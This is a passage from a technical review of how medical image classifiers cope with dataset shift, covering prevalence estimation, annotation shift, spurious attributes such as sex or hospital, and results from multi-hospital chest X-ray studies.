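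In step 4, the pipeline reports a pure prevalence shift when it fails to find a difference, and small samples make that failure more likely. Resampling shrinks the sample further. A reference set of 2,000 X-rays at 4% prevalence contains 80 pneumonia cases. To reach 30% by dropping healthy patients, as an early version of the study describes, the pipeline can keep only 187 of them. The second comparison then uses 267 reference images instead of the 2,000 used in the first.

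Step 5 can also fail when only the scanner has changed. The estimator in step 2 assumes label shift, so it tends to attribute the changed outputs to a change in prevalence. Resampling to that false prevalence can make the outputs match, and the pipeline then reports a mixed shift. This always happens in the 90/90 example, because a prevalence of 15% accounts for the flagged share exactly. A classifier with finely graded probabilities gives the test more to compare, because a new scanner and a change in prevalence usually alter the shape of the output distribution differently. Some shifts in the experiments also hardly affected the outputs, and the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women on chest X-rays.

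Roschewitz and colleagues created all their shifts by resampling existing datasets. Their prevalence shifts therefore satisfy the label-shift assumption, as in the earlier simulations, and their scanner shifts only change the proportions of scanners already in the data. A scanner that appears for the first time would probably be easier to detect. The experiments did not include shifts in which a disease's typical severity changes along with its prevalence, which might be harder to identify correctly. The pipeline also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, though hospital records of age, sex and equipment could often be used to tell which has changed.

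### When two sites label differently

Every test described so far compares images or outputs, so none can detect a change in how doctors label the same images. Castro and colleagues call this *annotation shift*, and their examples are hospitals with slightly different grading scales and hospitals where trainees label the images instead of senior radiologists. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying dataset shift, gives the example of sepsis, where changing the diagnostic criteria from SIRS to SOFA changes p(x|y).

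Annotation shift also changes what an estimated prevalence means. If the source counts only moderate and severe cases as disease, the estimators return the target's share of moderate and severe cases. If the target hospital also counts mild cases, the estimate will be lower than the prevalence in its own records, even if the estimator worked perfectly.

Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft, separates the patient's true state from the label that someone assigned. Annotation shift is then a change in p(assigned label | true state). A change in p(assigned label | x) would be easier to measure, but it is not enough to show annotation shift, because if a new scanner makes the same disease look milder, radiologists may give it lower grades without having changed their standards.

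Since the true state is usually unknown, the framework looks for a pattern in three kinds of evidence. It checks whether a classifier can tell the two sites' images apart, whether the shares of assigned labels differ, and how a model trained at each site errs at the other. The last check uses the *net direction* of the errors:

net direction = P(prediction too high) − P(prediction too low)

If site B calls mild cases positive and site A does not, a model trained at A will give too many negatives by B's labels, and a model trained at B too many positives by A's. The two net directions move in opposite ways, although the images look the same at both sites. In simulations, differences in the labelling threshold pushed the net direction as far as 0.5 from zero, while prevalence shifts of similar size barely moved it.

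Ianatchkova then used hip X-rays graded for arthritis on a five-point scale. Site A counted grade 2 and above as positive, while site B had the same images but counted grade 1 and above. A model trained and tested at A already had a net direction of 0.12, so that is the baseline for the other figures.

| Change at site B | Accuracy at telling the sites apart | Net direction, A's model at B | Net direction, B's model at A |
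|---|---|---|---|
| Looser labelling rule | 51% | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Looser rule, and 80% of grade 0 images removed | not given here | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blurred images with less contrast | 100% | positive | positive |

The looser rule moved the two figures apart, but by much less than in the simulations. Removing most of the healthy hips without changing the rule left both figures small and similar. Blurring made the images obviously different but caused no reversal, so the three kinds of evidence supported the right explanation each time.

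The pattern appears when one site labels consistently more strictly than the other. Ianatchkova notes that careless or inconsistent labelling could lower accuracy without skewing the errors in either direction. In the simulations, a scanner that changed how the disease itself looks also produced errors resembling annotation shift, even though the labelling rule stayed the same. The framework cannot tell the two causes apart without outside evidence, such as biopsies or an agreed expert reading.

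A hospital with some labels from the target site can test directly whether p(x|y) has changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate formal tests for changes in the labels, in the inputs and in the relation between them. The framework requires labels from both sites, whereas estimators of class priors are meant to work without target labels. A significant result does not show whether the patients, the scanner or the labelling rule caused the change.

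## Label shift combined with a spurious correlation

Hospitals that differ in how common a disease is often differ in who has it. At one hospital most pneumonia patients may be men, while at another the disease may be equally common in both sexes. Sex is then a spurious attribute, because a classifier can use it to help predict pneumonia at the first hospital but not at the second. The class-only estimators described so far do not account for this, so they can estimate a large change in prevalence when there has been none, even if sick men, sick women, healthy men and healthy women all look the same at both hospitals.

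### Why correcting for the class alone fails

Recall that p(x|y) is the average of p(x|y, z) over p(z|y), where z is the attribute. When the correlation changes, p(z|y) changes and p(x|y) changes with it, even if p(x|y, z) does not, so the label shift assumption fails. The classifier's error rates are averages of the same kind,

p_t(ŷ|y) = Σ_z p(ŷ|y, z) p_t(z|y)

so a confusion matrix measured at the source is wrong at the target.

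Take a classifier that flags patients at these rates:

| Share flagged | With the attribute | Without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 95% | 60% |
| Healthy patients | 40% | 5% |

At the source, 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy patients have the attribute, so the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5%. At the target, half of the patients in each class have the attribute, so the hit rate is 77.5% and the false-alarm rate is 22.5%. Prevalence is 20% at both sites.

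The classifier flags 0.2 × 0.775 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 33.5% of the target's patients. With the source's error rates, the two-class correction gives

(0.335 − 0.085) / (0.915 − 0.085) = 30.1%

The 30% estimate is 1.5 times the true prevalence. More data would not correct it, and nothing looks wrong, since 30% is a possible prevalence. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate if it uses only the flags.

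With unlimited data, the error in the estimate is

[π Δh + (1 − π) Δf] / (h − f)

where π is the true prevalence at the target, h and f are the source's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and Δh and Δf are the changes in those rates. Each change is a product of two numbers: how far the attribute's share of the class moved (40 points here) and how much the attribute alters the flag rate (35 points). That makes Δh = −0.14 and Δf = +0.14. The two cancel at a prevalence of 50%, but Δf dominates when the disease is rare. If the true prevalence at the target were 1%, the estimate would be 17.5%.

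The corrected probabilities are wrong too. At the source, 73% of flagged patients have the disease, but at the target only 46% do. Correcting for the estimated rise in prevalence from 20% to 30% changes the 73% to 82%, which is further from the truth. Using the true prevalence would not fix this, because it is the same at both sites and the correction would leave the 73% unchanged.

### Treating class and attribute as one label

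Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, proposed a simple remedy. If p(x|y, z) is the same at both sites, label shift does hold for the pair (y, z). A developer can therefore treat the pair as a single *expanded label* and use the existing methods on it. With two classes and a two-valued attribute, the classifier has four outputs instead of two. The procedure has four steps:

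1. **Predict the pair.** Train a classifier on source data to estimate p_s(y, z|x), and calibrate it on held-out source data with bias-corrected temperature scaling.
2. **Remove the source prior.** Divide each probability by the group's share of the source, p_s(y, z). The result is proportional to p(x|y, z), which is the same at both sites.
3. **Estimate the target's group shares.** Run EM on the target's unlabelled inputs, starting from the source shares, to get p_t(y, z).
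4. **Multiply and sum.** Multiply by the new shares, rescale, and add up the probabilities over z to get the probability of each class:

p_t(y|x) ∝ Σ_z p_s(y, z|x) p_t(y, z) / p_s(y, z)

In the example, suppose the classifier can also tell from the X-ray whether a patient has the attribute, as it often can with sex. It now has four possible outputs, and their shares at the target are 25.5% (flagged, with the attribute), 8% (flagged, without), 24.5% (not flagged, with) and 42% (not flagged, without). The only group shares that produce these figures are 10% diseased with the attribute, 10% diseased without it, 40% healthy with it and 40% healthy without it. This gives the correct prevalence of 20%.

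The table shows the probability of disease for each kind of patient. The middle column applies the class-only correction from 20% to 30%.

| Patient | At the source | Class-only correction | Expanded-label correction (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the attribute | 84% | 90% | 37% |
| Flagged, without | 25% | 36% | 75% |
| Not flagged, with | 16% | 24% | 2% |
| Not flagged, without | 1% | 2% | 10% |

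The class-only correction multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 1.7. Like any ordinary label-shift correction, it preserves the patients' ranking and so cannot affect the AUC. Correcting with the expanded label divides the odds by 9 for patients with the attribute and multiplies them by 9 for patients without it. The flagged patients most likely to be diseased at the source are then not the most likely at the target, and this change in ranking can affect the AUC.

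EM finds a unique answer only if the inputs contain enough information to tell all the groups apart. If a network comes to rely heavily on the attribute as a shortcut during training, it may never learn the signs of the disease, and Sun and colleagues warn that such a model is hard to adapt even after calibration. They therefore use *logit adjustment*, which trains the network as if every group were equally common and then restores the source shares.

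### Tests on digits, X-rays and group benchmarks

Their first test used Colored MNIST, in which the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and each digit is red or green. Colour is easier to recognise than shape. In the training data, colour and class went together in 95% of images, and Sun and colleagues tested the classifiers on 21 targets in which that figure ran from 100% down to 0%. They compared three kinds of classifier by AUC:

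- The ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the target moved away from the source.
- Classifiers trained to ignore colour did about equally well everywhere.
- The adapted classifier gave a U-shaped curve. It matched the colour-blind classifiers when colour and class were unrelated, where colour is of no use, and beat them when the two were correlated in either direction.

EM estimated the group shares from only 64 or 512 unlabelled images. With 64 images, even a count of the true labels would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a share of 25%. The results with 512 images were closer to those of an *oracle* that used the true group shares. Replacing the neural network with boosted decision trees gave similar curves.

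The second test used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The class was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the attribute was the patient's sex. Each input was a list of 1,376 features from a network pre-trained on other X-rays. A linear classifier predicted sex from these features better than it predicted effusion, with an AUC of 0.973 against 0.861, which Sun and colleagues attributed to breasts often being visible in the images. The training data again had a 95% association between class and attribute, and the three kinds of classifier ranked in the same order as on the digits. Without calibration, all the methods did worse and there was a large gap between EM and the oracle, which suggests that calibration matters mostly for estimating the group shares.

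Both tests created their shifts by resampling one pool of images, which guarantees that p(x|y, z) stays the same.

The third test used four standard benchmarks:

- CelebA has photographs of celebrities. The class is whether the person is blond, and the attribute is sex.
- Waterbirds has land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The attribute is the background.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences. The class is whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether negation words occur.
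- CivilComments has online comments. The class is whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it concerns a minority group.

*Group DRO* trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and *subsampling* discards examples until all groups are the same size. Each cell gives the accuracy on the worst group, then the average accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Largest group, source → target | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | Expanded label |
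|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 80.8 / 95.9 | 87.4 / 94.7 | 87.1 / 93.4 | 84.7 / 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 85.8 / 93.2 | 88.0 / 93.1 | 88.9 / 93.5 | 88.4 / 95.2 |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 68.6 / 82.7 | 76.8 / 81.2 | 67.9 / 72.2 | 76.3 / 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 68.2 / 88.0 | 79.7 / 84.5 | 76.6 / 79.6 | 79.3 / 85.0 |

Adaptation clearly improved average accuracy only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where the largest group became much less common. On CelebA and MultiNLI the group shares barely changed, so there was little to correct, and the adapted classifier was about as accurate as the ordinary one. On CivilComments it was 3 points less accurate. Sun and colleagues explain that the largest group became even more common at the target, which favoured the ordinary classifier because it specialised in that group. The accuracy for each group fits this explanation.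 When they tuned both models for average accuracy, the ordinary classifier got about 96% of one class right and only 52% to 55% of the other, while the adapted one got 87% to 92% of the first and 70% to 71% of the second. Still, a method with the true group shares and accurate probabilities should not reduce average accuracy, so the estimated shares, the probabilities or both must have been inaccurate.

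In the last column, the worst-group figures come from the logit-adjusted classifier before EM and the average figures come from the classifier after EM, so no single model achieved both. On CelebA, in the models tuned for worst-group accuracy, EM cut accuracy on one group from 85% to 51% while raising it on the two groups with the more common hair colour. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose on all four groups after EM. Adaptation maximises overall accuracy at the target, so it will reduce accuracy on a group that is rare there.

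### Adapting to the attribute or ignoring it

The main alternative is *invariance*, which means training a classifier whose output does not depend on z within each class. Group DRO, subsampling and logit adjustment without EM are all meant to achieve something like this.

Suppose an X-ray is so blurred that diseased and healthy patients are equally likely to produce it. At a hospital like the source in the example, 69% of patients with the attribute have the disease, compared with 3% of those without it, and these are also the correct probabilities for patients with the blurred X-ray. An invariant classifier ignores the attribute and gives both groups the overall prevalence, 20%. The attribute is most useful when the image is ambiguous and the correlation is strong, and it is no use when attribute and disease are unrelated, as at the target in the example. This is why the adapted curves were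 U-shaped. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also argues that unstable features can hold information that stable ones lack.

Invariance has the advantage of needing no data from the target and no estimate that could be wrong. A developer can ship one classifier to a hundred hospitals, including those with too few patients for EM. The classifier's performance is also predictable, but only under conditions that Sun and colleagues set out. The prevalence must stay the same, and the attribute must not affect the part of the input that shows the disease. For example, if the input were a single light that came on for patients with either the disease or the attribute, no training method could tell the disease from the attribute.

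Making the classifier invariant to z makes a change in prevalence easier to correct, though it doesn't correct the change itself. In the error formula above, Δh and Δf are proportional to how much the attribute alters the flag rate. If the attribute had no effect on the flag rate, the class-only estimator would work however the correlation changed, without needing z at the target. Shrinking the gap in flag rates from 35 points to 5, with h − f unchanged, would cut the error in the example from 10 points to about 1.5. For a hospital that only wants to estimate prevalence, this approach seems to me more robust, but the resulting classifier is less accurate wherever the attribute is informative.

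*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) first trains a classifier on only the stable features and runs it on the target site's unlabelled inputs. It then treats the predictions as noisy labels and uses them to learn how the unstable features relate to the class at that site. Training on all the features together would not help, because the noisy labels come from the stable features, which already predict them perfectly. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the method has to assume that stable and unstable features are independent within each class.

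Adaptation also raises a question of fairness. Two patients with the same blurred X-ray can get probabilities of 69% and 3% because one is a man and the other a woman. If the hospital treats anyone above 50%, whether each patient is treated depends on their sex. Some rules forbid this outright, and Sun and colleagues accept that their method does not answer such objections. They argue that people often want equal treatment because they want a model to work well in populations unlike its training population, and that adaptation serves this aim. Some X-ray features reveal a patient's sex or age, which raises a similar worry, and they respond that the same information allows better adjustment for a new population.

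That defence is weaker than it sounds, because overall accuracy can improve while accuracy for a small group falls, as on CelebA. Sun and colleagues say that anyone using z should check that it benefits people. They also warn that if the quality of the recorded labels differs between sites, the method may adapt to the difference and give biased results. But an invariant classifier is not automatically fairer. In the example, it would tell a woman at a hospital where the disease is rare in women that her chance of having it is 20% when the true figure is 3%, and she might have treatment she doesn't need.

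### When nobody knows which feature has shifted

The expanded label requires the developer to name z in advance. In a table of patient records with dozens of columns, any of them might be the one whose relation to the disease has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this *sparse joint shift*. The class and a few features, x_I, may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given x_I and the class, must stay the same:

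p_s(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_t(x_rest | x_I, y)

This setting reduces to ordinary label shift if no feature shifts. If one feature shifts and we know which one, it is the expanded-label case with that feature as z. It also covers the case where a few features change but p(y|x) does not.

Unlabelled data can be used to identify which features shifted only if the other features still separate the classes. More exactly, consider the truly shifted set and any other candidate set of the same size. Given the values of the features in both sets, the distributions of the remaining features must be linearly independent across classes, so that no class's distribution is a mixture of the others. This condition cannot hold if more than half of the features may shift, because the two sets together could then include every feature.

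SEES fits weights w(x_I, y) so that the weighted source matches the target's inputs. The version for discrete features tries each candidate set of shifted features. For a single shifted feature, it fits a weight for each combination of that feature's value and the class. It then checks how well the weighted source reproduces the target's counts of each predicted label together with each pair of feature values, and keeps the feature that fits best. Another version handles continuous features with a penalty that favours weights depending on only a few features. The weights give an estimate of the model's accuracy at the target, and the chosen feature serves as an explanation.

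Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts COVID-19 test results. At the source, 40% of young people and 40% of old people tested positive. They resampled the target so that 50% of young people and 80% of old people tested positive, as if a new variant had hit older people harder. The age mix stayed the same while most other features changed, so checking the features one at a time would have missed the importance of age, which SEES identified.

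| Method | Estimated fall in accuracy | Squared error of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 15.5 points | – |
| SEES | 16.7 points | 0.002 |
| BBSE (assumes label shift) | 26.3 points | 0.144 |
| KLIEP (assumes covariate shift) | 1.6 points | 0.573 |

This is a favourable case, since exactly one feature shifted and the resampling guaranteed the assumption. Chen and colleagues also tried shifts that they had not constructed, training a model on one US state or one year and estimating its accuracy on another. These are the typical errors in the estimated change, in percentage points:

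| Data | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The gains are smaller, and on the insurance data the discrete version was slightly worse than BBSE. SEES was also slightly worse than BBSE when only the class prior had changed, and its error tended to grow as more features shifted. I think the between-state results are the best evidence in this part of the literature, because nobody resampled the data to make the assumption true.

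SEES estimates a model's accuracy but does not correct the model. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives a formula for correcting the class probabilities under the same assumption. The formula needs features in separate columns, and the pixels of an X-ray don't count as such features, so a developer working with images would also have to supply attributes such as age and scanner type.

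### A group that is absent from the source

Every method described so far fails if one group has no source examples. If the first hospital never used its portable scanner on patients with the disease, for example, that group's source share is zero. The expanded-label correction then divides by zero, and the classifier has no examples from which to learn what those scans look like.

Ying, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* that correct predictions are still possible with two classes and a two-valued attribute z. They assume that p(x|y, z) is the same at both sites, that staff at both sites record z for every patient, and that only one group is missing. They treat the two values of z separately.

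The source data include both classes for patients scanned on the fixed machine, so this subgroup has ordinary label shift. Estimating its class shares by maximum likelihood and then applying the usual correction is enough.

For patients scanned on the portable machine, the source has only healthy people. Any pattern that is more common among the target's portable scans than healthy people can account for must come from the missing group. Let r be the healthy share of the target's portable patients. Then

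p_t(diseased | x, portable) = 1 − r × p_s(x | portable) / p_t(x | portable)

If a certain kind of image makes up 10% of portable scans at the source and 16% at the target, and r is 80%, half of the target patients with such images have the disease. A classifier trained to tell source scans from target scans gives the ratio of the two percentages, so there is no need to model the images themselves.

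The method's weak point is estimating r. Because the missing group's appearance is unknown, the same data could come from a few patients who look very different from healthy people or many who look almost the same. Ying and colleagues rely on an *anchor set*, a range of inputs that healthy patients sometimes produce and patients in the missing group never do. If 30% of healthy portable scans are in that range at the source and 24% of all portable scans are at the target, the healthy share is 0.24/0.30 = 80%. If 5% of diseased patients' scans also fell in the range, the target's figure would be 25%, and the estimated share of disease would drop from 20% to about 17%. A disease with very mild cases may have no anchor set, since some patients' scans will look normal. Their estimation formula also works only for the attribute value where both classes are present, and their proof that the whole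 model can be recovered assumes the missing group's share is known.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, which has 1,832 water birds on water, 2,905 land birds on water, 831 water birds on land and 6,220 land birds on land. They left every water bird on water out of the source and divided the other three groups between source and target in varying proportions, 50 times for each setting. In most settings, the method had higher accuracy and F1 scores than both the unchanged source classifier and a class-only label-shift correction. Its lead was clearest when the source contained 70% of the land birds on water, which were the only source images with a water background.

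The method could fall behind both simpler methods when either group on land became very small in the source or the target. For example, if a tenth of the source's water birds are on land, that group has only about 83 birds. Ying and colleagues regard this as a case with several missing groups, which their method does not cover. It also does not cover a target with a background absent from the source. With three classes and two backgrounds, it would need three anchor sets instead of one.

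Most invariance methods also fail when some groups are missing from the training data. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, tested methods on photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The training set contained every shape and every colour but only some of the combinations. Most of the methods did no better than ordinary training. Only their own method, which adjusts for the predictions of a deliberately simple model, consistently did better.

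### Labels for the attribute, and small groups

All this requires someone to record z for the source data. Hospitals usually know a patient's age and sex, but someone has to look at each image to label whether it contains a chest drain. Sun and colleagues trained with most of the z labels missing and used a model's predictions in their place. With 94% missing, average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on three of the four benchmarks. On CivilComments it fell from 85.0% to 80.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6%. The validation set kept all its labels throughout.

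Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that many methods advertised as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and that accuracy on the worst-performing groups drops severely without them. These labels may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and the people who supply them may be biased.

Attributes with many values are a further difficulty. Age in years cannot sensibly define groups, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the expanded-label method may not suit an attribute that is continuous or has many dimensions. Several methods avoid estimating a separate share for each group:

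- *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) uses the prevalence for each value of z, p(y|z), such as the rate of disease by age. The ratio p(y|x, z)/p(y|z) is the same at every site up to rescaling, so a hospital can multiply it by its own rates. It has to know z for each patient and have those rates.
- Nguyen and colleagues estimate p(y|z) at the new site with EM instead, using a small network that takes z as its input. In their tests on synthetic and real data this beat the methods they compared it with. If z is missing at the target, the method estimates only the class shares, so it then depends on the assumption that fails in the example above.
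- Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, assume that the log of the importance weight is a straight-line function of z, with a different line for each class. The correction to a patient's log-odds is then α + βz. It would be zero under covariate shift and a constant under label shift, and here it varies with the attribute. Estimation is possible if the rest of the input still affects the probability of disease at enough different values of z.

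*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best classifier for the target can be worked out even when z is not recorded there and is known only indirectly at the source. The source data must also include two other kinds of variable, *proxies* for the hidden subgroup and *concepts*. The method did better than adjustments for label shift or covariate shift, but got worse as the shift grew.

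Small groups remain a problem even with perfect labels. In the worked example, diseased patients without the attribute make up 2% of the source. If a developer has 1,000 labelled source patients, the 60% flag rate for that group comes from about 20 people and has a standard error of 11 points. An error of that size in either direction changes the estimated prevalence among target patients without the attribute, who make up half of the target, from 20% to 17% or 25%. The class-only estimator avoids this noise because it measures the flag rate on all 200 diseased patients, but its estimate is off by 10 points.

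Adding attributes makes the assumption about p(x|y, z) more believable but the groups smaller. With age, sex and race each reduced to two values, there are 16 groups for a single disease, and with ten such attributes there are 2,048. A developer therefore has to choose the few attributes most likely to affect both the image and the diagnosis. If an important one is left out, its distribution within each group can still differ between sites, which causes the same kind of error as in the class-only estimate.

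## Records from hospitals and other real sites

Most of the shifts described so far came from resampling, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. When a classifier moves between real sites, the class prior usually changes together with the patients, the equipment and the way people assign labels. Data from these sites show how large the changes are and which occur together, but rarely which one made the classifier worse.

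### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The proportion of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Correcting a Mount Sinai classifier for the lower proportion at NIH would mean dividing each patient's predicted odds of pneumonia by about 43.

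They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and tested all three on X-rays that were not used to train any of them. The table shows each network's AUC.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

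If the hospitals had differed only in prevalence, each network's AUC would have been about the same at all of them. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, so p(x|y) differed too.

Zech and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At these cut-offs, the Mount Sinai network's positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that were real) was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. If only the prevalence had changed, it would have been about 2.0% at NIH. So the difference in prevalence explains nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value but none of the fall in AUC.

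### How a difference in prevalence becomes a shortcut

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' own patients. In almost three-quarters of the sick–healthy pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this rule alone had an AUC of 0.861.

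A network can easily apply such a rule, because X-rays carry many signs of where they were taken. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

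The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of Mount Sinai's portable scans came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

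To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the shortcut, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split of positive cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
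| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The wider the gap in prevalence, the better the network seemed to do on patients from the two hospitals. In the most extreme sets, knowing only the hospital would give an AUC of about 0.76. In Indiana, the network seemed to do worse as the gap widened, but this is less certain because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% intervals there overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the network trained on the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

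This is both label shift and a shortcut. The class prior differs between Mount Sinai and NIH, so pooling their data creates a correlation between the class and a spurious attribute, the hospital. Within the pooled data, the hospital is useful evidence, because a patient at Mount Sinai is more likely to have a pneumonia label. Using it becomes a mistake in Indiana, where the marks of the two training hospitals are missing or mean something else. In the CheXpert experiment of the previous section, Sun and colleagues could re-estimate how common each group was because both sexes appeared in the source. Here the training data include no Indiana patients, so an expanded label made of disease and hospital would have no source examples for any Indiana group.

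The pooled network had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital network, perhaps because it had more training data. But testing it only on the two training hospitals would have overstated its performance in Indiana, because its AUC there was 0.931.

Training on equal prevalences removes the incentive for this shortcut, but matching these two datasets by discarding images would mean dropping about 98% of either Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases or NIH's X-rays without pneumonia. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, argue that this approach is unlikely to scale to many institutions, especially when nobody knows the prevalence in advance.

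They tested another method on 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia on unskewed data, then froze all but its last layer and trained that layer to detect heart failure on data in which they had deliberately made heart failure correlate with old age. On test patients for whom that correlation did not hold, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.66 and their method gave 0.84. The method requires unskewed data on a related disease, and the change in prevalence must be corrected separately.

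### Why Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia

Zech and colleagues offer two explanations for Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the program that labeled the X-rays from the radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive when the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

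These explanations would affect prevalence estimates differently. If sicker patients explain the figure, pneumonia at Mount Sinai probably looks more severe, and error rates measured there would overstate how many cases the classifier catches elsewhere. If looser labels explain it, the problem is annotation shift, and an estimator trained at Mount Sinai would return NIH's share of *possible* pneumonia, which could be far above 1.2%. Zech and colleagues write that they could not fully assess which factors produced the differences between hospitals because they lacked detailed patient information.

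### What a change in prevalence does by itself

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, by Godau and colleagues, measures the damage done by changes in prevalence alone, using real medical images and artificial shifts. It covers 30 public tasks, from chest X-rays and brain scans to microscopy and keyhole surgery, with between 1,200 and 121,583 images each. Godau and colleagues held back 30% of each dataset to represent a deployment site and subsampled it to create class imbalances of up to ten to one.

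The shift also distorted performance estimates. Scores from the balanced development data differed from those at the simulated site by as much as 0.18 for accuracy, 0.46 for F1 and 0.32 for the Matthews correlation coefficient. After recalibration, the largest gap in accuracy rose to 0.41, but this need not mean the correction failed. A two-class classifier that can only guess is right 50% of the time on balanced data. If it is corrected for a site where one class is ten times as common as the other, and so always predicts that class, it is right 91% of the time there, a gap of 0.41.

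Their workflow requires an estimate of the new site's prevalences but no new labels until the final check:

1. Estimate the prevalences from medical records, epidemiological studies or unlabelled data, after checking that the disease causes the image and not the other way round.
2. Recalibrate the classifier with importance weights and a constant for each class.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, using the new site's prevalences.
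4. Give each patient the diagnosis with the lowest expected cost.
5. Validate the result on actual data from the site.

The *expected cost* in steps 3 and 4 is

EC = Σ_k p_t(k) Σ_j c_kj R_kj

where R_kj is the share of class k that the classifier labels j, and c_kj is the cost of doing so. Suppose that missing a sick patient costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. The 90/90 test costs 0.1 × 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.18 per patient at 10% prevalence, and flagging nobody costs 0.90. At 1% prevalence the test costs 0.108 and flagging nobody costs 0.09, so a hospital with that prevalence would do better to ignore the test than to act on every flag.

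The 25% average saving in expected cost mentioned earlier comes from the 24 two-class tasks. Few developers seem to recalibrate. Of 53 papers published between January 2020 and early March 2023 that used any of the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three-quarters did not say how they turned scores into decisions.

In the first version of the study, the researchers supplied the prevalences, which they knew because they had created the shift. An extended version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that a program can estimate them accurately and reliably from the data. That should make the workflow usable at a hospital with no reliable records. But the 25% gain was measured on subsampled data, where only prevalence changes, and the hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in other ways too. The simulated imbalances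 were also milder than the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH.

### A class that the target does not recognise

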